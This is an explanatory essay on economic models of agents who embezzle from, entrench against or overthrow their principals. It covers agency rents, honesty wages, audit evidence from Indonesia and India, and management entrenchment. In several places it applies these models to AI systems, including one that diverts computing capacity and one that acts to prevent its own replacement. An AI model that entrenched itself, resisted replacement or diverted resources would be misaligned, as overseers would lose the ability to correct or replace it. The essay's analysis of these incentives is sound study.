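# Models of agents who can expropriate or overthrow their principals

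## Agency rents and the assumption that contracts are enforced

The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone else to do a job the way one wants it done. The principal delegates a task to the agent, who has some freedom over how to do it. Examples of principals and their agents are shareholders and managers, landlords and tenant farmers, and a government and its army. The problem arises when the agent and the principal want different things and the principal cannot see everything the agent does or knows. *The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001), a textbook of contract theory, treats conflicting aims and private information as the basic ingredients of the subject.

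Most principal-agent economics deals with fairly mild misconduct. The agent works less hard than the principal would like, or hides what the job really costs, and both sides remain under a contract that a court will enforce. Some agents have more drastic options. A cashier can empty the till, a chief executive can make dismissal ruinously expensive, a partner can leave with the clients, and a general can arrest the president. A smaller and more scattered literature models agents like these. Economists have also begun to study AI systems as agents that can do worse than slack. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) likens their reward functions to unavoidably incomplete contracts.

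### A manager and a bonus

Suppose a shop owner hires a manager for one season, which ends in a success or failure that everyone can see. The chance of success is 0.8 if the manager works hard and 0.5 if she slacks, so the owner cannot tell from the result whether she worked hard. For her, working hard is as bad as losing 3 units of pay. She has no savings from which to pay a fine, so the worst the owner can do after a failure is pay her nothing. She cares only about her average pay, minus 3 if she works hard, and her next best alternative is worth 0 to her.

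Let the owner offer a bonus b for success. Hard work then gives her 0.8b − 3 on average, and slacking gives her 0.5b. She works hard only if

0.8b − 3 ≥ 0.5b.

This is an incentive constraint, which requires that the agent do at least as well by acting as the principal wants as by doing anything else. Here the constraint is 0.3b ≥ 3, so the smallest bonus that works is 3/0.3 = 10. With that bonus the manager expects 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5. She would have taken the job for anything that made up for her effort, so the whole 5 is surplus to her. Economists call this surplus an agency rent, which is the amount an agent receives above the least it would accept to do the job. The agent receives it because the principal cannot fully observe or control what the agent does.

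If the owner could watch the manager work, he would pay her a flat 3 and there would be no rent. The rent would also vanish if she had enough money to lose, a case Laffont and Martimort work through in general terms. Here, the owner would pay her 5 after a success and take 5 from her after a failure. She would still work hard because the gap between the two outcomes is still 10, but her average pay would be 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3, exactly the cost of her effort. A manager with savings of 2 would keep a rent of 3. For an agent with nothing to lose, the rent is the cost of effort times the chance of success without effort, divided by the amount effort raises that chance, which here is 3 × 0.5/0.3 = 5. Theorists still combine hidden effort with limited liability (a floor under what anyone can take from the agent). *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability*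 (Martimort, Poudou and Thomas, 2025) applies the combination to a buyer who procures from a seller with private information about costs.

Rival candidates can't bid the rent away by accepting a smaller bonus. A candidate hired for a bonus of 8 would get 3.4 from working and 4 from slacking, and so would slack. A candidate with savings could buy the job by paying the owner 5 up front, but the manager in this case has no savings.

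### What keeps the rent modest

The rent is limited because the owner can refuse to offer the bonus. The formula alone would allow a large rent. If hard work raised the chance of success only to 0.6, the bonus would have to be 30 and the rent would be 15. In the original case, the bonus costs the owner 8 on average, so he offers it only if effort brings in at least 8. Since effort adds 0.3 to the chance of success, success must be worth about 27 more to him than failure. An owner who could observe effort would want it as soon as that difference passed 10. Between 10 and 27, the owner forgoes effort that would be worth more than it costs. His refusal causes this loss, but it also caps the rent at what the effort brings in for him minus what it costs the agent.

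The actions available to the agent also matter. Stole's *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (1993) uses the standard setup, in which the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the agent then picks an action from a given set. In the shop example, the manager can work hard or slack, but she has no option to seize the shop halfway through the season.

Laffont and Martimort explicitly assume outside enforcement, meaning that a court, police force or other third party is strong enough to hold both sides to their contract. In their model, a benevolent court can impose penalties on whichever side departs from the agreement. They call this assumption "apparently innocuous because, in equilibrium, no penalty is ever paid", but point out that judges may themselves need a reason to enforce contracts. They suggest that judges do so to keep a good reputation. They concede that this explanation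 is awkward, because if reputation works so well, it might also get the principal and the agent to behave efficiently without the court.

A result by the economist James Mirrlees, which Stole reproduces, illustrates how much a strong enforcer can achieve in the theory. Suppose the agent's output varies around its effort in a bell curve, and punishment is unlimited. The principal can then come as close as he likes to the outcome he would get if he could observe effort directly. He pays a flat wage and threatens a severe punishment for extremely bad results, which a diligent agent hardly ever produces. The threat works only to the extent that someone has the power to carry it out.

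*Contracts between Legal Persons*, a review essay, says that the leading surveys of contract theory, such as Laffont and Martimort's book, do not discuss the role of courts in enforcement. This is slightly unfair to Laffont and Martimort, whose 2001 draft has a short section on weak courts. In their model, an agent signs a contract before learning how costly the job will be, and may want to refuse if it would lose money. If the agent refuses, the court enforces the contract anyway with some probability and adds a penalty. If that probability is one half and the penalty is 4, the agent will accept a loss of up to 4 rather than refuse. With no court, the principal must offer a contract under which the agent never loses, so he pays some extra rent and gets somewhat less output. Even then, the worst the agent can do is refuse to produce.

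### One more action

Now add seizure to the manager's list. Seizure is any action by which the agent takes the principal's assets or position against the principal's will, from theft to a coup. Write q for the seizure probability, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Write V for what success is worth to the agent, and F for what the agent has after a failure, punishment included. An agent who makes the attempt forfeits its pay. It stays loyal only if

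value of loyal service ≥ qV + (1 − q)F.

This no-seizure constraint requires loyal service to be worth at least as much to the agent as an attempt to take over. The left side is net of the cost of effort, and it includes future pay only if the agent expects to get it. *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) gives soldiers a choice of this form. A coup succeeds with a fixed probability and brings lasting military rule. If it fails, the soldiers return to ordinary work under a democracy, and the government withholds their wages for the period of the attempt.

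Diversion and entrenchment are often discussed alongside outright takeover. Diversion is the agent's use of entrusted money or resources for its own purposes. In an old example quoted by Laffont and Martimort, Adam Smith describes French tenants who took every chance to use the landowner's cattle for haulage, which earned profits the tenants kept, instead of for ploughing fields whose crop they shared with the landowner. An agent entrenches itself by making its own dismissal costly or impossible. An agent can do either without ever attempting a takeover, but both may improve its position if it later attempts one.

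Suppose the shop manager has the keys to stock worth 40. If she tries to seize it, she has a one-in-ten chance of getting away with it and is left with nothing if she fails. Seizure is therefore worth 4 to her, while the job is worth 5, so the rent that the owner pays to make her work hard also deters her from stealing. The rent acts as an efficiency wage, which is pay above the agent's alternative that gives the agent something to lose if the principal catches or dismisses it.

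If the stock is worth 400 instead, seizure is worth 40, and the owner has to raise the value of the job from 5 to 40 although the work is no harder. The agent's average pay is then 43, of which 3 covers her effort and 40 depends entirely on what she could take.

Fear of punishment can do part of the work that pay would otherwise do, but it does less of it as q rises, because punishment only follows failure. With stock worth 400:

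| Seizure probability q | Required value of the job if failure leaves her with 0 | Required value if failure leaves her with −20 | Loss on failure needed to keep her loyal in a job worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 22 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 190 | 390 |
| 0.9 | 360 | 358 | 3,550 |

Better observation would remove the rent in the ordinary case, but here it helps only if it lowers q or makes the penalty for failure worse. A president may see the tanks coming and still be unable to stop them. Laffont and Martimort write that if the agent had no private information, the principal could offer a contract that controlled it perfectly, which is true as long as somebody can enforce the contract against the agent.

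It also isn't obvious that the owner should pay for the manager's loyalty. If we ignore her ordinary work and assume that failure leaves her with 0, then when her attempt would succeed with probability q = 0.9, the owner can pay her 360 to protect stock worth 400 and keep 40. If he pays nothing, he keeps the 400 one time in ten, which is also 40 on average. Paying makes him better off only if the attempt would destroy something of value, or if failure would hurt the manager enough to reduce the payment she requires.

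### When the agent is already in place

An owner who finds the price too high can decline to hire a manager, but this prevents seizure only if he decides before giving her control. Once a manager in control learns that she is about to lose her job, she has no future pay to protect. The value of loyal service falls to that of her next best alternative, here 0, so any seizure with a positive expected value becomes attractive. The same problem arises in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, where a new democracy cannot immediately disband a large army inherited from the old regime. Until it can, it must either make large concessions to the soldiers or accept a high risk of a coup.

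Already holding the post also changes an agent's bargaining position. In the standard model, the principal makes the only offer, and an applicant who rejects it takes the next best job. That job is the applicant's disagreement point, meaning what the applicant gets if bargaining fails. An agent already in the post can instead try to expropriate or overthrow the principal. If the expected payoff from trying, qV + (1 − q)F, is larger than the value of the next best job, it becomes the agent's disagreement point, and the principal has to bargain against it.

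A principal can make loyal service more valuable without a huge payment today by promising a long stream of future pay, but only if the agent believes the pay will come. The principal often faces a commitment problem, in which a party cannot credibly promise future behaviour because it will later gain by breaking the promise. Suppose a student asks a friend to help carry furniture upstairs today and promises to return the favour next month. Once the furniture is upstairs, the student gains nothing by keeping the promise. A friend who expects this may refuse to help, even though the exchange would have benefited them both.

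A court can often enforce a promise between strangers, but in politics there may be no one to do that. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) describes a case in which neither side can rely on the other's promise. Rulers who promise a reform can gain by going back on it, and reformers who promise to compensate the rulers for giving up power have no reason to pay once the rulers have given it up.

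In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the government is in the same position as the reformers. Soldiers know that the democracy will cut the army as soon as it can, so they disregard promises of later pay. They value loyal service only for what the government can pay them now, which may be worth less to them than the prospect of ruling the country.

The shop owner can lose only the stock. Other principals have much more to lose, and they often entrust it to the most capable agents they can find, who are also the most likely to succeed if they try to take it. Does the agent's rent stay bounded as q and V grow?

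## Embezzlement: agents who handle the money

If an agent can steal from its principal but cannot overthrow it, the agent's rent depends mainly on how much it can take and how likely it is to be caught. The usual starting point is Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), which studies police officers, inspectors and other enforcers open to bribes and proposes paying them an efficiency wage.

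### The wage that keeps an agent honest

Suppose an inspector earns a wage w and could earn v elsewhere. She has a chance to take b, which might be a bribe or cash from the safe (or computing capacity, if the agent is an AI system). Her employer detects the theft with probability d. He then recovers b and dismisses her without pay, so she ends up with v. If he does not detect it, she has both b and her wage. Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, a set of teaching slides from MIT, writes the comparison down in this form. She stays honest if

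w ≥ dv + (1 − d)(b + w).

Taking (1 − d)w from both sides and dividing by d gives

w − v ≥ b(1 − d)/d.

The left side is the premium over her outside wage. If she can take 100 and her employer catches half of all thefts, the premium has to be at least 100. If he catches one in ten, it has to be at least 900.

The premium climbs so steeply because a thief loses her wage only if the employer detects the theft. In an open seizure, the agent gives up its pay whether or not the seizure succeeds. If the inspector openly tried to seize the same 100 with a nine-in-ten chance of success, and fell back on her outside wage if she failed, a premium of 90 would be enough to deter her. Secret theft can therefore cost more to deter than open theft of the same amount.

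Embezzlement can also cost more to deter than to tolerate. An inspector on the ordinary wage who steals 100 and gets away with it nine times in ten costs her employer 90 on average. Deterring her with a one-off premium of 900 would cost ten times that. A premium makes more sense if the job lasts. Suppose the inspector has a chance to steal 100 every year, and values each year's pay at 5 percent less than the same pay a year earlier. If she is dismissed, she loses the premium for this year and every later one, so a premium of 45 a year is worth 45/0.05 = 900 to her.

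| Detection chance d | Premium if the job is a one-off | Premium per year in a lasting job | Average yearly loss if the employer tolerates theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 900 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 495 | 99 |

In a lasting job, paying the premium saves the employer money as long as d is above the rate at which the agent discounts the future, here 5 percent. At d = 0.01, the employer would do better to let the agent steal, unless the theft does further damage, as when a bribed inspector passes an unsafe building. The formula sets no limit on the rent as d falls towards zero, but the employer's willingness to pay limits it, as it limited the shop manager's bonus.

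### Making the agent pay for the job

People would pay to get an inspector's job with a premium of 900, and Becker and Stigler suggested charging them for it. In Olken's version, the state sells the job for b(1 − d)/d, so the inspector is no better off overall than she would be elsewhere, but still has 900 to lose once she is in the post. A bond works in much the same way: she deposits 900 when she is hired, and her employer returns it with interest if she leaves with a clean record. A pension that she forfeits on dismissal and the deferred reward that a ruler promises a governor have a similar effect.

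In theory, a large enough bond lets the employer save money by almost eliminating audits. When d is 0.01, a bond of 9,900 deters a theft of 100, and the inspector earns no rent.

But she needs to have 9,900. If d is 0.1 and she has saved only 300, she can post a third of the bond and her employer has to provide the other 600 as rent. She also has to believe that she will get the money back, because an employer who holds 9,900 of her money can gain by falsely accusing her of theft. Olken makes this point about the sale of jobs, arguing that high entry fees would encourage the state to fire people without cause, so in practice the state should not let d fall to zero. The bond moves the commitment problem to the employer. An independent court could solve it by hearing the inspector's case, but the court would have to be willing to rule against her employer, the state.

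### A contract that follows the cash

In Becker and Stigler's model, an inspector either steals or does not, and an employer who catches her knows what she did. A manager who runs a business can instead take a little every week and blame poor sales. *Optimal Security Design and Dynamic Capital Structure in a Continuous‐Time Agency Model* (DeMarzo and Sannikov, 2006) derives the best contract for investors who never see what the manager takes.

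In the model, the business's takings vary at random around an average that everyone knows, but only the manager sees the actual figure. She reports an amount and hands it over. She keeps a fraction λ of any cash she hides, and the rest is spent on concealing it. She has little money of her own, so investors can't fine her. They can pay her, hold back her pay, or close the business.

The contract tracks the manager's promised value, W, which is the total future pay she can expect if she is honest. In an example with invented numbers and, for now, no interest, average takings are 100 a week, λ is one half, W starts at 60, and she could get 20 by leaving.

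Suppose she reports takings of 80, which is 20 below average. The contract cuts W by half the shortfall, from 60 to 50. If takings were really 100 and she hid 20, she gains 10 from the hidden cash and loses 10 in promised pay, so she is no better off. A cut of less than half the shortfall would make hiding cash profitable. A larger cut would also prevent theft, but it would bring an honest manager closer to dismissal after every bad week. Reports above the average raise W at the same rate.

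With interest and payments included, the rule over a short period is

change in W = interest on W − pay received + λ × (reported takings − average takings).

W also has an upper limit, say 80. While W is below it, investors pay the manager nothing and let the promise build up, because a higher W gives her more room for bad luck. They pay her any excess over the limit in cash. They don't delay her pay forever because she is less patient than they are and would need more money later to make up for the wait.

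The lower limit on W is 20, the amount the manager could get by leaving. Once W reaches 20, investors have no promised pay left to cut and the manager could hide cash without losing anything, so they close the business. If W starts at 60, it reaches 20 after the manager reports 80 for four weeks.

Since the manager never gains by hiding cash, she does not do it. Any manager the investors dismiss is therefore an honest one who had a run of bad weeks, and the investors know this when they dismiss her. The dismissal is wasteful, but the threat of it kept her earlier reports truthful.

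DeMarzo and Sannikov show that the firm can get the same result with ordinary finance. The manager holds a share λ of the equity, and the firm has long-term debt and a credit line that it draws on in bad weeks. With the numbers above, the credit limit is (80 − 20)/0.5 = 120. When W is 60, the firm has drawn 40. The manager could borrow the remaining 80, pay it out as a dividend and let the firm default. Her half of the dividend would be 40, and with the 20 from leaving she would have 60, exactly what she expects from carrying on honestly.

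The contract would also be the same if the manager could slack but not steal, provided investors want her to work hard all the time. This is surprising, because a slacker can only lower takings by a fixed amount, while an embezzler can take as much as she likes whenever she likes. As long as investors can close the business, preventing theft does not require a stricter contract than preventing slacking.

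### What happens if investors cannot close the business

The model assumes that when W reaches 20, the business closes and the manager leaves with exactly 20. DeMarzo and Sannikov then relax this assumption in different ways and show how much the results depend on it.

Investors may not want to close the business when the limit is reached, because both sides may do better by writing off some debt and carrying on. If the manager expects this, the limit does not deter her. A contract that survives such renegotiation must raise the lower limit, at which investors close the business with some probability. This contract allows less credit and makes the project less profitable. Investors can break even only if they put in no more capital than they could recover by liquidating.

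A manager who can leave and quickly set up a new firm creates a similar problem. The sooner she can start again, the more she gains by leaving and the less dismissal hurts her. If she can start again immediately and at no cost, the result is the same as with renegotiation. In the example, if the amount she could get by leaving rose from 20 to 50 and the upper limit stayed at 80, the credit limit would fall from 120 to 60.

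Private benefits of control have the opposite effect. A manager who enjoys running the firm has more to lose, so investors can lend her more. But this too depends on their power to remove her, because if she could hold on to the firm, the same enjoyment would give her a reason to do so.

If the manager could block the closure altogether, she could report no takings every week and keep half of what came in, without any penalty. Investors who foresaw this would not fund her.

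### Audits of Indonesian roads

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the part of the theory about detection in 608 Javanese villages that were about to use government money to surface a dirt road. A typical village received about $8,800. A local team bought the materials and hired the labour, and its members shared a fee capped at 3 percent of the project's cost. Before construction began, Olken told randomly chosen villages that the government audit agency would definitely audit them. In the other villages, the chance of an audit stayed at about 4 percent.

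To find out how much money had disappeared, Olken had engineers dig core samples out of the finished roads to estimate the sand, rock and gravel in them, while surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. He also had four short test roads built to learn how much material goes missing without any theft. The missing share of reported road spending was 27.7 percent in villages without the promised audit and 19.2 percent in audited villages. Overall, he estimates that audits reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points, although one specification for the roads alone gives a statistically insignificant 4.8 points.

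Audits that were certain to happen removed less than a third of the missing spending, probably because they did not make punishment certain. In the honesty-wage formula, d is the chance that the agent loses both the job and the stolen money, and an auditor can visit every village without making that happen. The auditors reported at least one fault in 90 percent of the villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and would not support a prosecution. The main threat was that the auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Village heads who faced an election within two years had more to fear from this, and Olken estimates that missing spending under audit fell to about 6 percent in their villages.

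The audits also changed how people took advantage of the project. The auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. Overall, about 30 percent of households had paid work on the project. Olken thinks hiring relatives was probably a substitute for theft, though he says the officials may have hired them because they trusted them to work.

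There is less evidence on wages. In a 2003 study presented in Olken's slides, Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky examined hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires during a corruption crackdown. Prices for identical supplies fell by about 15 percent in the first nine months, and were still about 10 percent lower than before the crackdown after the auditing eased. Hospitals with better-paid purchasing officers paid detectably less only in this later phase, not before the crackdown or at its height. This roughly fits the formula, because a good wage deters nobody if d is close to zero, and even a modest wage may be enough when auditing is intense.

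### Stealing less now to steal more later

An agent who expects to steal in the future also has a reason to keep the job. *Corruption Dynamics* (Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2013) calls this the golden goose effect and looks for it in India's rural employment guarantee. The programme entitles each rural household to 100 days of paid work a year. Local officials report the days worked and pay the workers, and many officials invent extra days and keep the wages for them.

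In May 2007 the state of Orissa raised the programme's daily wage from 55 to 70 rupees. This made each invented day of work more valuable to officials, which on its own should increase theft. But it also made their jobs more valuable, so they had more to lose if a superior caught them. To separate the two effects, Niehaus and Sukhtankar used projects that paid by output instead of by the day. The reform didn't change those rates, so officials could steal no more from these projects than before, but they could expect to steal more from later daily-wage projects.

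Niehaus and Sukhtankar compared official records with what households in the sampled villages said they had worked and received. After the wage rise, theft from the output-based projects fell by about 78 rupees per village per day, from an average of 102. It rose again in June, as the monsoon approached and most projects were about to stop for the season, as one would expect if officials were looking ahead. They estimate that theft rose 64 percent less than it would have under a temporary wage increase. The 90 percent confidence interval in their 2012 draft runs from 8 to 120 percent, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

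They also estimate that theft from the programme was worth between 150 and 1,100 times the officials' pay. At that ratio, even a tenfold pay rise would hardly change what an official stands to lose. He fears losing the chance to steal, which therefore works as an efficiency wage that the principal never decided to pay.

A permanent crackdown makes each theft riskier, but it also makes the job less worth keeping, so agents have less to lose if they are caught. In Niehaus and Sukhtankar's model, it therefore reduces theft by less than a temporary crackdown does, and increases theft on projects it does not cover. Olken's audits were for a single project, so they may overstate what a permanent audit programme would achieve.

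The golden goose effect also requires that officials can steal only a little at a time. In the model, an official can report no more days than the village has registered workers, so waiting for the next project is worthwhile. If he could take many years' worth at once, the prospect of future thefts would restrain him much less.

### What the embezzler cannot touch

Becker and Stigler's inspector can take the money, but she can't change d, the chance of detection. With b = 100 and d = 0.1, a premium of 900 is just enough to keep her honest. If she could halve d to 0.05, perhaps by befriending the auditor, the required premium would rise to 1,900, and she would start to steal if her premium stayed at 900.

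Olken's slides include a version in which d varies. Each thief is harder to catch when more officials steal, so d equals the share of officials who are honest. If b and the premium are both 100, no official wants to steal when more than half are honest, and all of them do when more than half are thieves. A short crackdown could then have a permanent effect by pushing the share of thieves below half. A single thief still can't change d by much.

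The agents in the other models have no more power than this. Niehaus and Sukhtankar's official can lower his risk only by stealing less. DeMarzo and Sannikov's manager controls the books and the dividends, but not the investors' right to close the firm. In Indonesia, the village teams did not control the audit agency, whose scores broadly agreed with those of Olken's own engineers.

Tunnelling, the transfer of a company's assets to its controlling owners, is a harder case. Suppose a man owns 30 percent of one company, enough to control it, and all of another. He has the first company give the second an asset worth 100, and 40 of that is lost in disguising the deal. The second company gains 60, while his stake in the first falls by 30, so he is 30 better off at the other shareholders' expense. In DeMarzo and Sannikov's terms, λ is 0.6, and he would gain nothing from the deal if he owned at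 least 60 percent of the first company. But their contract also relies on outsiders who can remove the manager or close the firm when the money runs short. Here the man who takes the money also chooses the board, so the other shareholders can take him to court but cannot dismiss him.

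## Entrenchment: agents who make themselves hard to replace

Unlike the owner in the tunnelling example, a hired chief executive who owns hardly any shares does not control the board, which can dismiss her at any time. She can still keep her job and raise her pay by making sure the company would do badly without her. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, model how a manager can do this with the company's money.

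### Projects that suit the manager

One of their examples is a railway with spare cash. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the existing lines will earn 300 under the current chief executive and 280 under the best replacement the board could hire. She can pay out the company's 100 in cash as a dividend or spend it on new track, which will earn 90 if she runs it and 50 if someone else does. The track has no resale value. After choosing, she negotiates her pay with the board and gets half the difference between what the company earns under her and what it would earn under the replacement.

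| | Dividend | New track |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings under her | 300 | 390 |
| Earnings under the replacement | 280 | 330 |
| Her pay | 10 | 30 |
| Left for shareholders, including any dividend | 390 | 360 |

The track costs 100 and earns 90, so shareholders would prefer the dividend. She builds it because it triples her pay. Shareholders lose 30, of which 10 is waste and 20 goes to her.

Firing her afterwards would not help. The board may realise the track was a mistake, but it cannot recover the 100. Even if the replacement worked for nothing, shareholders would have 330, compared with 360 if they keep her. This depends on the investment being irreversible. If the company could resell the track for 100, a replacement would do so, and building it would not have raised her pay. Shleifer and Vishny likewise think hiring workers is a poor way for a manager to entrench herself, since her successor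 can easily fire them.

A stake in the company gives her some reason to avoid waste, but with these numbers she prefers the dividend only if she owns more than two-thirds of the shares.

The same problem can block good investments. If the track earned 110 under her, it would be worth building. But her pay would rise to 40, leaving shareholders with 370, less than the 390 they get with the dividend. A board that foresaw this would veto the track even though it is profitable. This is a commitment problem, since she cannot bind herself not to exploit her stronger position.

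### How far the manager overinvests

In the general model, the manager chooses an amount I to invest, at a cost of p per unit. The investment earns aB(I) under her and a₀B(I) under the replacement. Here a and a₀ measure how good each of them is at running it, and a is larger. B(I) rises with I, but more and more slowly. Her pay is an increasing function f of the difference in earnings, and she owns a share s of the company. She chooses I to maximise

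s × [aB(I) − pI − pay] + pay, where pay = f((a − a₀)B(I)).

If her pay were fixed, shareholders would want her to invest until one more unit earned exactly what it cost, which happens when aB′(I) = p. She instead carries on until

s[aB′(I) − p] + (1 − s)f′(a − a₀)B′(I) = 0.

The second term is positive because more investment always widens the gap between her and the replacement. The first term must therefore be negative, so the last unit she invests earns less than it costs.

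Suppose that a is 10, a₀ is 8, B(I) is 2√I and each unit costs 1. The manager owns a tenth of the company and again gets half the difference in earnings. The best investment is 100, which earns 200 and so adds 100 after its cost. She instead invests 361, which earns 380 and adds only 19. This raises her pay by 18, from 20 to 38, but destroys 81 of value, which illustrates Shleifer and Vishny's warning that the pursuit of fairly small rents can cause large losses.

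In this equation, only the manager's own shares restrain her. Shleifer and Vishny expect that in practice the board or a hostile acquirer would eventually step in if profits fell too low. They also allow for a lenient board, which keeps a manager until the company earns much less than it would under someone else. A manager can try to make the board more lenient by influencing who joins it, but Shleifer and Vishny don't model this.

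### Secrets and personal loyalties

The argument applies to anyone who values their job, and it would cover an AI system that acted to prevent its own replacement. Shleifer and Vishny mention a secretary who designs a filing system that nobody else can understand, and a plant manager who always has an unfinished project that only he can complete.

A manager can also entrench herself by making unwritten promises. If she tells valuable employees that she will promote them later, they have a reason to stay for as long as she does. These promises depend on her reputation and, unlike written contracts, would not bind the company under a new manager, so some of the company's value leaves with her. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of Steve Ross, the head of Warner, who was one of the best-paid chief executives in the United States. His friend Steven Spielberg threatened to stop making films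 with the studio if Ross left.

When an executive dies suddenly, the company's shares sometimes jump, which suggests that the company is better off without him. The board may have kept him because, if fired, he could have taken loyal customers and staff to a rival. When he dies, the company probably keeps many of them and no longer has to pay him.

Managers who fear that someone else could run the existing business better have a reason to buy a different one. The theory therefore predicts that acquisitions will often lower the buyer's share price, while sales of divisions will nearly always raise the seller's. Shleifer and Vishny cite several studies in which buyers lost value, but they admit that it would be very hard to rule out the simpler explanation that managers buy companies because they enjoy running them.

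### Borrowing to avoid dismissal

A manager who wastes too much gives someone a reason to remove her, even if removal is expensive. In Zwiebel's *Dynamic Capital Structure under Managerial Entrenchment* (1996), managers who like to build empires but are only partly entrenched respond to this threat by voluntarily taking on debt to restrain themselves.

Suppose ousting a manager takes a takeover fight costing 30, and she would like to spend 50 on projects that are worth nothing to shareholders. A challenger would then gain 20 by removing her. Nobody would believe a promise to spend less, because she could go back to her plans once the challenger left. So she has the company take out a loan that commits 20 of its future cash to the lender, and pays the borrowed money to shareholders. If she spent the 20 owed to the lender on her projects, the company would default and she could lose her job.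 She can still waste 30, but removing her would cost just as much, so nobody gains by doing it.

The threat of dismissal limits the manager's rent here even though nobody carries it out. It limits the rent only to 30, because she borrows just enough to keep her job, while shareholders would like her to commit all 50. A later paper, *Dynamic Capital Structure under Managerial Entrenchment: Evidence from a Structural Estimation*, also finds that entrenched managers issue less debt than would be best for shareholders, in a model where shareholders can remove a manager at a cost.

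### Borrowers who can withdraw their skill

Debt restrains a manager only if the lender would rather enforce it than settle for less. *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore, 1991) studies an entrepreneur whose skill makes the project profitable. If she breaks the contract, a court will hand the project's assets to the lender, but it can't make her work. The lender also can't seize her past earnings, which she keeps in a private account.

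In one of their examples, a project lasts three years and earns 10 a year with her in charge, 30 in all. Without her, the assets would earn 4 a year, or 12. Suppose she has agreed to repay 8 a year, a total of 24. At the start she threatens to walk out unless the lender accepts less. The lender could take the assets and get 12, or bargain with her over the 30. In Hart and Moore's bargaining game, each side has the same chance of making the decisive offer, so bargaining gives the lender half, which is 15. In general the lender gets

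the larger of L and R/2,

where R is what the project will still earn with her and L is what the assets will earn without her. A lender who foresees this will never lend more than 15. If the project costs 20 to start, it won't go ahead unless she can put in 5 of her own, even though it would return 30.

The entrepreneur can commit her labour for only a short time. She can credibly promise the lender 8 of the 10 she earns this year, because the lender can seize the cash if she defaults at the end of the year. But she can't credibly promise another 8 next year, because she could threaten to quit at the start of that year, and the lender would then settle for 5.

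If the assets earned 6 a year without her instead of 4, L would be 18, so the lender would lend up to 18 and she would need only 2 of her own to start the project. Becoming easier to replace weakens her in later bargaining but helps her to raise money now. Rajan (2012), in a presidential address to the American Finance Association, argues that growing firms go through a similar change. An entrepreneur who wants outside finance has to standardise the business until everyone in it is replaceable, including herself, because financiers gain control rights that will get them repaid only after she has done so.

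The equal split comes from the particular bargaining game, which Hart and Moore call very stylised, though they suspect other games would give broadly similar results.

*When Managers Can't Commit* (Wang 2011) modifies Zwiebel's model so that the manager's hold on the firm is partly inalienable and creditors cannot simply take the firm over. Creditors would rather renegotiate with a very good manager than lose her, so debt does little to restrain her, as in DeMarzo and Sannikov's case of renegotiation. In this version, only less able managers can use debt to fend off a takeover. A more capable agent may thus be less able to promise restraint credibly, because the principal has more to lose by punishing the agent.

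### Employees who can take the business with them

In Hart and Moore's model, an entrepreneur who quits leaves the assets behind. But an employee can sometimes leave with the most valuable thing in a business, if it is a method, a design or a list of clients. *The Firm as a Dedicated Hierarchy* (Rajan and Zingales, 2001) studies young firms whose founders face this risk. The founder needs employees to work with this critical resource, but has to give them a reason to protect it instead of stealing it.

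The principal can choose who gets close to a resource. In a steep hierarchy, he deals with one deputy, who directs everyone else. In a flat hierarchy, all the employees report to him. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the choice can depend on how easily someone could take the resource.

Suppose the firm has six employees. In the steep version, a deputy who leaves takes the other five with him, because they have only ever worked for him. If he copies the resource, his new firm is worth 300. In the flat version, an employee leaves alone and competes with the founder and the five who stayed, so a successful copy is worth only 20. In either version, an employee who tries and fails gets nothing. The no-seizure constraint requires a loyal employee's job to be worth at least q times the value of the copy. Supervising six people directly costs the founder 40 more than supervising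 one deputy.

| | Founder's cost, steep hierarchy | Founder's cost, flat hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Factory, q = 0.05 | 15 | 6 + 40 = 46 |
| Consulting firm, q = 0.9 | 270 | 108 + 40 = 148 |

Someone who leaves a factory needs another factory to compete with the founder, so q is low and the founder can safely rely on one powerful deputy. Consultants need little more than their knowledge and clients, so the founder of the consulting firm avoids giving anyone a following large enough to start a serious rival. He still pays 108 in rents, more than the factory owner pays in total.

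Rajan and Zingales predict that large, steep hierarchies will dominate industries where production needs a lot of physical capital, and that flat ones will dominate where it depends on human capital. They also expect steep hierarchies to promote by seniority and flat ones to use up-or-out rules, under which employees who aren't promoted have to leave. Promotion by seniority gives junior staff a reason to stay, much as a pension does. An up-or-out rule makes sense in a law firm, for example, because by the time a lawyer knows the clients well enough to take them with her, she has either become a partner with a share of the profits or left.

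### The cost of replacement as a limit on the rent

If the principal is free to dismiss the agent, the agent's rent can't exceed the cost of replacing the agent, which is the earnings lost under a successor plus the expense of removing the agent. If the agent asked for more, the principal would do better to dismiss it. An agent with all the bargaining power gets a rent equal to the full cost, and a weaker one gets part of it. The railway's chief executive got half of a gap of 60. Zwiebel's manager can waste money up to the 30 that it costs to remove her. Hart and Moore's entrepreneur gets the whole gap between R and L when L is more than half of R, which comes to 12 in the example with assets worth 18.

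To keep his employees, the founder in Rajan and Zingales's model must also pay them at least what they could gain by leaving. He will do so only if losing them would cost him more.

The shop manager and the inspector earned rents but could not change how hard they were to monitor, whereas an entrenched agent can raise the limit on its own rent by choosing projects that suit it, hiding how the work is done or making colleagues loyal to itself. A political leader who weakens the checks on her own office also makes herself harder to remove. But if the principal can always shut the business down, the cost of replacement can't exceed what the business is worth to him. Hart and Moore's entrepreneur has to leave the lender half of the returns even when the assets are worthless without her.

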